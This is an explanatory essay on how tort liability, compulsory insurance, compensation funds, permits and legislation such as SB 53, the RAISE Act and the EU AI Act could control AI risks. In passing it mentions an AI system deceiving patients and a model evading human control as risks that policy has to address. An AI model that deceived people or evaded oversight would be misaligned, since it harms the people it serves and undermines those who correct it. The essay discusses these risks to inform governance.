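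Developers might also prevent near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. Suppose a $1 million filter stops the system from deceiving patients but does nothing about the catastrophic risk. The filter saves the developer an expected $92 million in compensation and punitive damages. After buying it, the developer again has only $10 million a year at stake and won't spend $50 million to address the catastrophic risk. Weil's formula gives developers little credit for superficial fixes while some related accidents remain, but a developer pays nothing under it if no one has grounds to sue. Weil acknowledges this weakness and relies partly on compulsory insurance to address it.

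### Can a jury estimate the risk?

A jury would have to estimate the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened. Weil suggests that organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models for dangerous abilities, could help. For each route to disaster, they would estimate the chance that the system could follow it, and the chance that it would if it could. If those were 10% and 1%, the risk from that route would be 0.1%. The jury should judge what the developer could have known at the time, so the later accident can help testers decide which routes to examine but should not raise their estimates.

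Experts would still disagree widely about the risk. If one put it at 0.01% and another at 1%, N would be $9 million by the first estimate and $900 million by the second. In the AXRP interview, Weil argued that juries need only be right on average, because developers respond to what they expect to pay. He added that a regulator needs to know even more, since it has to decide what developers should do as well as how large the risk is. His first argument depends on juries' errors cancelling out. With no past catastrophes to compare against, it would be hard to discover that their estimates were consistently ten times too high or too low.

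A fixed formula would make awards more predictable. The economist Robin Hanson proposed one in which damages rise with each item an accident matches on a checklist of ways AI could kill everyone. Weil objects that many items are matters of degree, such as whether a system is improving itself, and that weighting them equally is arbitrary. He would accept a formula set by statute if its inputs were easier to estimate than those his own approach requires.

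Overestimating risk would keep useful systems off the market. If juries put the developer's risk at ten times its true level, a system worth $500 million a year would face about $900 million in expected punitive damages, although its expected harm was $100 million. Weil's reply, that liability slows a developer only when the expected harm approaches the benefits, therefore depends on the awards being roughly accurate.

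Developers could also move to a country with weaker rules. Weil points out that they would remain liable for injuries in countries with stronger rules, but a court there can't easily collect from a company with no local assets. He therefore wants treaties under which countries enforce one another's judgments.

### Would American courts allow it?

Under current law, punitive damages require malice or recklessness, so a developer that was merely careless wouldn't owe them. Weil also writes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that there is no precedent for basing them on a catastrophe that didn't occur. He thinks courts have the power to change both rules but probably won't. Polinsky and Shavell argued decades ago that punitive damages should make up for cases in which wrongdoers escape payment, but courts have not adopted their approach.

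The Constitution also limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would satisfy the guarantee of due process. In the clinical trial example, the ratio is 45 to 1, and a limit of 9 to 1 would reduce the punitive award to $180 million. The developer would then expect to pay a total of $30 million a year, so it would again decline the $50 million precaution. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court also barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a company directly for harming people outside the case. Most of Weil's award reflects danger to such people.

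Weil thinks legislation is the more likely route. A state could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness for AI cases and announce the new rule before any accident, which a court can't do. He argues that a statute might also satisfy the Supreme Court's concern that companies have fair notice of what they could owe. It might not settle the objections to the ratio or to punishing harm to strangers.

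These obstacles support the view of Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung that tort law should mainly fill gaps until regulation is in place. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the central problem, which is that developers impose risks on others. His reply is strong when a developer can pay for the harm, but for the largest risks it depends on legal changes that he considers unlikely to come from the courts.

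### Should developers have to buy insurance?

Compulsory insurance would bring in an insurer with enough money to pay. If the law required $100 billion of cover, the developer would pay a fair premium of $100 million a year. If the insurer could confirm that the $50 million precaution removed the risk, it would drop the premium, and the developer would save money by taking the precaution.

This works only if insurers can see how careful their customers are. Shavell described a power company worth $200 million that has to buy $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. If its premium doesn't depend on how well it trains its staff, it may train them less well than it would have without insurance, when its own $200 million was at risk. An uninsured AI developer worth $10 billion would pay $5 million to remove its 0.1% risk, because that avoids an expected loss of $10 million. With full cover at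 a fixed premium, it would gain nothing by spending the $5 million.

Insurers can't rely on past claims alone to judge AI developers. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) note that the length of tasks AI agents can complete alone has been doubling about every four months, so past claims soon reflect outdated systems. They want insurers to test systems directly, much as they might hire hackers to test a client's computer security. The lead author works for an AI insurer, which has an interest in the market's growth.

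Weil would require developers to carry more insurance for systems with more dangerous abilities. A regulator would estimate the worst harm a system could do, and the developer could release the system only after persuading an insurer to sell a policy the developer could afford. This would restrain a developer whose managers didn't believe in catastrophic risk, because the insurer would be risking its own money.

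A rule requiring $100 billion of cover would stop a release if insurers offered at most $10 billion. Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer AI policies worth billions of dollars by 2030, but only if they cooperate on testing and data. Until such cover exists, a high requirement would in effect give insurers a veto over new systems. The people at risk would get more protection, but they would have no say in whether a system is released or in the price charged for allowing it.

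Requiring developers to hold a minimum amount of assets would not depend on insurers, but it would also shut out smaller companies that could pay the expected cost of the risk they create. Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant with expected losses of $100,000 and possible losses of several million. An owner with $1 million could easily pay the expected cost but would fail a $2 million asset test. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) again finds that asset and insurance requirements can both improve safety but may exclude companies with few assets.

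A cap on liability would make insurance easier to sell. American law caps what nuclear plant operators owe after an accident, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favours strict, limited liability for a narrow class of AI catastrophes, with the developer alone responsible. Weil objects that a cap makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing catastrophes. For example, with a $10 billion cap, even a developer worth $100 billion would expect to pay only $10 million for the 0.1% risk, so it would decline the $50 million precaution that it would have bought without the cap.

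### Who pays for the insurance?

Even when a company can pay in full, strict liability can leave the people it protects worse off by making them pay for the duplicate insurance Geistfeld objects to. Suppose strict liability would prevent $10 of injuries per customer each year, but the company would have to charge each customer $30 more a year to insure against hospital bills that their own policies already cover. Each customer would be $20 worse off, unless their health insurance became at least $20 cheaper. Geistfeld thinks scholars who favour strict liability for AI have largely overlooked this cost. He is the Reporter for the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, so his view could influence how American courts approach the question.

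The argument is strongest for customers with good health insurance. It is weaker for people without insurance, and for lost wages and pain that a health policy doesn't cover. It is also weaker for a pedestrian who never uses delivery robots, who gains from safer ones without paying the higher price. The argument doesn't help much with catastrophes either, since a disaster large enough to bankrupt a developer could bankrupt health insurers too.

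### What insurers now refuse to cover

Until recently, most business insurance policies didn't mention AI, so insurers often had to pay for AI accidents by default, which the industry calls "silent" cover. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) expect insurers to add policies that expressly cover AI, as they did for hacking. Cyber insurance also began with small, specialised policies and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. They therefore think fears that AI will be uninsurable are exaggerated. In their earlier article, they also treat the available insurance as relevant to how much liability courts should impose.

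So far, American insurers have moved faster to exclude AI than to cover it. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms, introduced three optional exclusions for general business liability insurance (Rosanes 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*).

| Form | What it lets an insurer exclude when generative AI is involved |
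|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Claims under cover for products and completed work |

By April, Chubb, Travelers, AIG, Berkshire Hathaway and W.R. Berkley had filed to use these forms or their own versions. A review of state filings found 2,369 records of such exclusions in force across 49 states by mid-year. Rosanes (2026) adds in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that no state-approved product replaces the lost coverage.

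*Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) reports that the broadest exclusion applies to injuries "arising out of" any trained model that can create content or responses, including computer code. If a robot hits a pedestrian because of a fault in code that a chatbot wrote, the insurer could argue that the exclusion applies, even though the robot itself generated no text. Lyons expects many disputes of this kind.

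A company that can't get liability insurance has more reason to prevent accidents, but the people it injures may not be fully compensated. If a small company has $500,000 in assets and no insurance, a person with $2 million of injuries can collect at most $500,000 from it. An adequate policy would have paid in full.

Some insurers do cover AI risks. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are writing this cover expressly into their policies. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 26 insurance products and exclusions and found that 14 expressly covered some AI risk. Munich Re, for example, has insured since 2018 against models becoming less accurate as conditions change. The study relied largely on what insurers advertise, so the actual contracts may cover less.

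Leung and colleagues identify the failure of a widely used model as the clearest new problem for insurers. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. If a fault in one of those models injured the customers of 10,000 businesses, their insurers would face all the claims at once. An insurer can handle a large loss at one business much more easily, because premiums from the others help pay for it. Trout and colleagues recommend that ordinary policies exclude the risk of such widespread failures for now. The harm that liability deters least would then also lack private insurance.

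### Pools and compensation funds

For catastrophes, Trout and colleagues suggest that frontier developers could form a mutual, an insurance company they would own together. They also discuss government guarantees and catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn interest but lose money if a disaster happens. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) draws on vaccine injury schemes and nuclear liability to design a global system for compensating AI harms. Some American states already run a simpler version for road accidents, with funds that pay victims when the driver at fault can't.

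A fund can pay victims without proof of carelessness, but its effect on safety depends on how it charges developers. Suppose ten developers each have a 0.1% chance per year of causing $100 billion of harm. The fund needs $1 billion a year to cover the expected claims, or $100 million from each developer. One developer could eliminate its risk by spending $50 million, which would reduce the expected claims by $100 million. If all ten contribute equally, that developer's contribution falls by only $10 million, so it won't take the precaution. If each contribution depends on the developer's own risk, its contribution falls by the full $100 million, so it will.

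The fund would also take a century to collect $100 billion at that rate, ignoring interest. If the disaster came in the fifth year, the fund would have $5 billion, and the government would have to lend or give it the rest. Trout and colleagues warn against waiting until a disaster to arrange a guarantee. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers withdrew terrorism cover, which froze construction projects and grounded aircraft until governments intervened. A guarantee agreed beforehand would let victims receive compensation, but taxpayers would bear the cost that developers now leave to victims, unless developers paid for the guarantee according to their risk.

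## When should AI activity need permission in advance?

Insurance and compensation funds help people after a disaster. A government can act earlier by requiring companies to get permission before they train or release a dangerous system. The delivery-robot company in the earlier example could never get consent from all 500,000 residents of a city, but it could apply to the city's transport department for a permit. The department would then hold a veto on behalf of residents who have no practical way to use one themselves.

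### How a public veto resembles a property rule

A government has three main ways to stop an activity, and they differ in what happens if officials do nothing.

| Tool | If officials do nothing | Closest private rule |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | The activity can't begin | Property rule, with the public as holder |
| Stop order | The activity continues | Property rule that officials have to invoke |
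| Criminal ban without permits | The activity remains a crime | Inalienability rule |

Requiring permission in advance, rather than ordering a stop later, matters most when nobody can undo the activity. If a developer publishes a model's weights on Monday and an agency orders the developer to stop on Friday, thousands of people may already have copies. A stop order works better for a model that runs only on the developer's own computers, because the developer can switch it off.

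The comparison with property has limits, because a regulator does not own the right and may not sell it. A homeowner can turn down $1 million out of spite or accept it and keep the money, but an official who refused a robot permit out of spite or pocketed money for granting one would be abusing the office. Officials have to apply the test in the statute, and a company can usually challenge a refusal in court.

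Residents also lose the individual choice that a property rule gives the holder of a right. One resident might accept the risk from robots for $100, while another might refuse $1 million. The department makes one decision for both and usually pays neither. A permit resembles a liability rule in that respect, because an official's valuation replaces each person's own.

### Shavell's four factors

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better.

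| Factor | Favours regulation when | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | Officials know more than the company | Mostly favours liability |
| Ability to pay | The harm could exceed the company's assets | Favours regulation of catastrophic risks |
| Chance of escaping suit | Victims often can't identify or sue the company | Favours regulation, especially of published models |
| Administrative cost | Supervision is cheap compared with lawsuits | Favours regulation of the few frontier developers |

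Developers know far more than officials about how their models behave and what safeguards would cost. Officials may know more about some dangers, such as which details would help someone build a biological weapon, because some of that information is secret. Both may know little about a new type of model.

Inability to pay weakens liability only for the largest harms, but developers can also avoid lawsuits over smaller ones. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* compares two ways of releasing a model that can help with cyberattacks. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, the developer's logs may contain evidence that an attacker used it. If the developer publishes the weights, the attacker can run the model privately, and victims will struggle to prove which model was involved. The developer therefore faces fewer successful claims if it publishes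 the weights, even though that is the riskier form of release.

A June 2026 draft of a federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would give the US government's AI testing centre $100 million a year (Bullock, 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*). That administrative cost equals the expected yearly harm from one developer with a 0.1% chance per year of causing $100 billion of damage. The centre would justify its budget by removing one such risk, though developers would have compliance costs as well. Supervising every shop that uses a chatbot would be much harder to justify, because most of them will never cause serious harm and liability costs little until someone is hurt.

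The factors conflict for frontier AI, which is a reason to use both regulation and liability. Shavell (1984) found in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* that neither is always better. Regulators make mistakes because they lack information, and liability is too weak when companies can't pay or victims don't sue. Using both generally works better than using either alone.

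### How liability can discourage testing

Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the basis of accident law for AI. He disagrees with Weil's view that courts will look only at how a developer tested a model, not at whether it should have released it. In 2014, for example, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. A court could similarly find that releasing a dangerous model was careless in itself, but only after someone had been hurt and had sued.

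Ramakrishnan worries mainly that the prospect of lawsuits discourages developers from looking for dangers. A company that investigates can cite its diligence as proof of care. But its records may also help victims prove that the model caused their injuries and that the company knew of the danger, which can lead to punitive damages.

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of containing a hidden fault that would cause $50 million of harm. A $1 million investigation would reveal the fault, which the developer could then fix for $15 million. Without the investigation, victims would have only a 20% chance of proving their case.

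- For society, investigating saves $5 million of expected harm and costs $2.5 million, including the expected cost of the repair.
- For the developer, investigating costs the same $2.5 million but saves only $1 million in expected damages.

The developer therefore doesn't investigate. Strict liability wouldn't change this if the missing evidence concerned the cause of the harm, because victims must prove causation under either rule. Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability could make matters worse, because under negligence a developer that publishes weights to avoid leaving evidence at least risks being found careless for publishing them.

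Makers of cars and chemicals face the same temptation, but regulators can require them to test and disclose. Ramakrishnan considers the problem more serious for AI because some of the worst risks, such as a model evading human control, are still poorly understood, and developers are best placed to discover them.

Liability can also encourage recklessness in a company that already faces ruin. If a developer expects to lose a lawsuit for more than it owns, another accident can cost it little more. It might rush out a riskier model in the hope of earning enough to survive, which Ramakrishnan calls a "gamble for resurrection".

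He suggests that legislatures could add several penalties to ordinary damages:

- extra damages if the developer did not take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm
- extra damages if it did not hire independent experts to investigate its risks
- personal liability for directors and officers if it had no such experts before a catastrophe
- extra damages or personal liability if a catastrophe might have been avoided by a precaution that a comparable developer used

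In the example, damages of just over $125 million instead of $50 million would make investigating worthwhile. But if victims had only a 2% chance of proving their case, damages would have to exceed $1.25 billion, which the developer might be unable to pay. An inspector who could always tell whether the investigation had taken place would need to threaten a fine of only just over $1.5 million, because the fine would not depend on an accident or a lawsuit.

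Ramakrishnan doubts that extra damages would be enough. He wants the law to require frontier developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and to give officials or independent private experts the power to check that they do so before harm occurs. An article he wrote with Dean Ball describes options ranging from disclosure duties to the close government involvement typical of nuclear safety, so such oversight need not mean a permit for every model.

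His view has changed since 2024, when he wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous abilities had not yet emerged. He now thinks they are emerging, while the understanding of AI safety is still at an early stage.

### What a permit system could get wrong

A regulator that knows less than the companies it supervises may approve a dangerous model or demand useless tests. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) favours mandatory transparency as a starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. A rule written for chatbots in 2024, for example, might require tests for offensive language but not for an agent's ability to break into computers.

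Hiring outside experts solves only part of this problem. Ramakrishnan notes that many leading independent testers used to work for the large developers, may still own shares in them, and need the developers' cooperation to access models. Bullock warns that auditors chosen and paid by developers will compete by being lenient. An agency could reduce these conflicts by licensing auditors and revoking the licences of those who approve everything.

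A government's inexperience can also be a reason to start regulating early. Bullock argues that a government can't build technical expertise in a few days when an emergency arrives, so it should begin with modest duties and learn from them. This argument is stronger for disclosure and audits than for permits, because an inexperienced agency does less damage by misreading a report than by blocking a useful model.

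A refusal or a long review delays the benefits of a model. Suppose the developer with a 0.1% yearly risk of causing $100 billion of harm has a model that will produce $500 million of benefits over one year, before a better model replaces it. Without a review, the expected net benefit is $400 million. A review that removed all the risk would be worth a delay of up to about ten weeks, and one that removed half the risk would be worth up to about six. A six-month review would do more harm than good even if it removed all the risk. But if the yearly risk were 0.4%, the expected harm would be $400 million, and even a six-month review that removed the risk would be worthwhile.

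Permits can also protect established companies from competition. A $20 million approval process would stop a start-up with $10 million, but it is a minor expense for a company with $20 billion in revenue, which might even welcome it. Lawmakers can limit this effect by exempting small developers. For example, the federal FRONTIER bill would impose different duties on developers of different sizes, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But a small developer with a dangerous model may be the least able to pay for an accident, so an exemption based on size can remove supervision where liability is weakest. A threshold based on a model's capabilities would avoid this problem but would require testing the model.

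### What existing laws let governments stop

The most ambitious American state bill would have banned some releases, but the laws that followed mostly require information.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | What the government can stop |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Release of a very large model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No ban on release; fines for breaking disclosure rules |
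| New York's RAISE Act | Due to apply from January 2027 | No ban on release; fines for breaking disclosure rules |
| EU AI Act: prohibited practices | In force since February 2025 | Practices such as social scoring |
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Sale of systems that have not passed the required checks |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Enforceable since August 2026 | Availability of a model that the European Commission orders withdrawn |

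SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on essential services. Developers would also have needed a way to shut their models down. They would have judged the risk themselves, without needing a permit, and the state's attorney general could have sued them if they got it wrong.

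Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it focused on the largest and most expensive models rather than on where people used them, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. A small model that controls a power grid may be more dangerous than a large one that writes advertisements. But a general-purpose model can do both jobs, and its developer may not know which job a customer will give it.

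A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which leaves the decision to release a model with the developer. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and they must report serious safety incidents to the state. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. If a developer promises in its framework not to release a model with a certain flaw, but would earn $500 million by releasing it anyway, a $1 million fine works more like a small fee than a prohibition.

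The law also does little to control what a framework contains. Bullock reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, complied by describing its safety practices in brief and general terms. California can penalise a developer for breaking the commitments in its framework, but has no realistic way to make it commit to more.

New York's legislature at first went further, passing a version of the RAISE Act in 2025 that would have forbidden large developers to release models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to SB 53. Illinois has since enacted a similar law that adds outside audits, but Bullock thinks its vague standards for auditors won't guarantee rigorous audits.

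The EU AI Act goes further than the state laws. Among other practices, it prohibits social scoring, building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet, and using AI to infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban on inferring emotions works as an inalienability rule, unlike the nudification ban for adults, because an employee can't make the practice lawful by accepting a bonus for it. Companies that use a prohibited practice can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

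High-risk systems under the EU AI Act include software that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness. Before selling one, the provider will have to assess its risks, check the quality of its data, arrange for human oversight and confirm that it meets the Act's requirements. For most stand-alone systems, the provider does this last check itself, so the rule resembles prior approval but nobody outside the company has to approve the system. AI used in products such as medical devices often needs approval from an outside body.

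The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, a job applicant rejected by faulty software can still use discrimination and data protection law, but the provider doesn't have to pass the Act's checks before selling the software.

### Stop orders in Washington

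The US government has already blocked two frontier models without a law written for the purpose. On 12 June 2026, it used its export control powers to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered even those inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, so the company disabled both models for every customer, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June after reviewing its national security concerns, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

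Bullock calls this a de facto licensing system. He objects that, whether or not the danger justified the order, the government relied on powers designed for other purposes and gave the company no fair process. A statute could name the official in charge, set the test for blocking a model and let the developer appeal. Without such a law, developers don't know what would get their next model approved, and the public can't tell whether officials would block a dangerous model from another company.

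Members of Congress and companies have proposed several kinds of veto:

- A bill from Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).
- Senators have discussed a duty to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophes, combined with a government power to block unsafe releases. Developers could appeal to a federal court. As of mid-September they had published no text, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
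- Anthropic's own draft would allow a block only if there were an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).
- The Ban Superintelligence Act would require permits for work on "advanced" AI, with prison terms of up to 20 years for the worst offenders. A new government department could change the definition of "advanced" over time, as Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, explains.

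Anthropic's test would leave out some risks worth stopping. A near-certain loss of $900 million falls below the threshold. A $100 billion loss is far above it, but if the yearly risk is only 0.1%, a judge might not call the threat imminent. Anthropic has an interest in keeping the power narrow, though a developer also has good reason to want a test that officials can't stretch to punish a company they dislike. The Ban Superintelligence Act has the opposite problem, because a department that can redefine "advanced" can extend its veto without another vote in Congress.

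### Can Washington cancel state AI laws?

The Trump administration spent a year trying to override state AI laws without an act of Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). An executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override some state AI rules.

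The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the Commission has the power to do this. EPIC is right that an executive order can't repeal a state law, but lawsuits and the loss of funding can still pressure states. Colorado replaced its main AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department, though those challenges may not have been the main reason.

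Congress can preempt state laws, so the wording of its bills matters more. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have overridden, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. It defined development to include a developer's pre-release decision that a model was safe enough. A state that revived SB 1047's ban on dangerous releases would probably have lost in court.

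The draft would have left the public with a weaker veto in return. It provided for federal audits, but Bullock thought it was unclear what would happen if an auditor found a developer's safeguards inadequate. He would accept federal rules that replaced only the similar state rules on transparency, incident reports and audits, but he thought the draft's wider preemption made it harmful overall.

Its main sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced the FRONTIER bill in July with narrower preemption. The bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas of risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A ban on dangerous releases doesn't obviously fall under any of these. In November Trahan proposed narrowing preemption further, so that federal law would set a minimum and states could keep stricter rules. A developer would then have to follow the strictest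 state's rules or stay out of that state, the patchwork that supporters of preemption want to avoid.

None of these proposals had become law by the end of November. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Those bills, like the NO FAKES bill, will lapse in early January unless they pass first.

### Should following the rules protect a developer from lawsuits?

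The FRONTIER bill would preserve generally applicable laws, so a person injured by an AI system could still sue for negligence. A legislature could instead grant a compliance shield, which protects a developer from damages if it followed the safety rules.

Suppose a developer has run every test the law requires, and its model is still expected to cause $20 million of harm a year. Its engineers know of a safeguard, unknown to the regulator, that would cost $6 million and cut the harm to $5 million. If the developer is strictly liable, it buys the safeguard, because paying $11 million for the safeguard and the remaining harm is better than paying $20 million. If it is completely shielded from liability, it owes nothing for the harm either way, so it doesn't buy the safeguard and society is $9 million worse off.

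Suppose a start-up with $1 million creates the same risk. It won't buy the safeguard even without a shield, because it can't lose more than $1 million, so the required tests are the public's main protection. Liability makes well-funded developers use what they know, while regulation sets a minimum standard for those that couldn't pay full damages. A shield can therefore undo much of the benefit Shavell found in using the two together.

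If a jury wrongly decides that a reasonable developer would have taken a precaution that costs more than it saves, a shield keeps other developers from wasting money on it. A shield also gives companies a stronger reason to follow the rules. Both advantages depend on the quality of the regulator's review.

American law already varies in this way. Courts usually treat compliance with safety rules as evidence of care but not as a complete defence. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), however, the Supreme Court held that the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) approval of a medical device barred most state-law claims about its safety. The FDA had examined that device in detail before it went on sale. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Court let a patient sue over inadequate warnings on a drug even though the FDA had approved the label.

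Filing a safety framework under SB 53 is a much weaker reason to shield a developer from lawsuits than the approval in *Riegel*, because no official has to find the model safe. If filing were enough, a developer could gain immunity by writing a few general paragraphs. The framework should instead help victims, who could compare what the developer promised with what it did.

The RISE Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would shield AI developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their AI, if the developers publish information about how their models work. This would shift the cost of errors to the professional. In the surgeon example, having the professional bear that cost was better only while the AI was fairly inaccurate, so the shield would become harder to justify as the AI improved.

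Ramakrishnan would make it easier to sue in some cases. If a chatbot encouraged a child to commit suicide, for example, he would let a jury infer from the chatbot's behaviour alone that the developer had been careless. The developer could still try to persuade the jury that it had taken reasonable care, and could use its compliance with the safety rules as evidence.

A narrower shield could also reduce developers' fear of investigating, which worries him. The law could protect developers from punitive damages if they promptly reported a danger and took reasonable steps to fix it, while still requiring them to compensate anyone the model injured. Developers that hid the danger would lose the protection.
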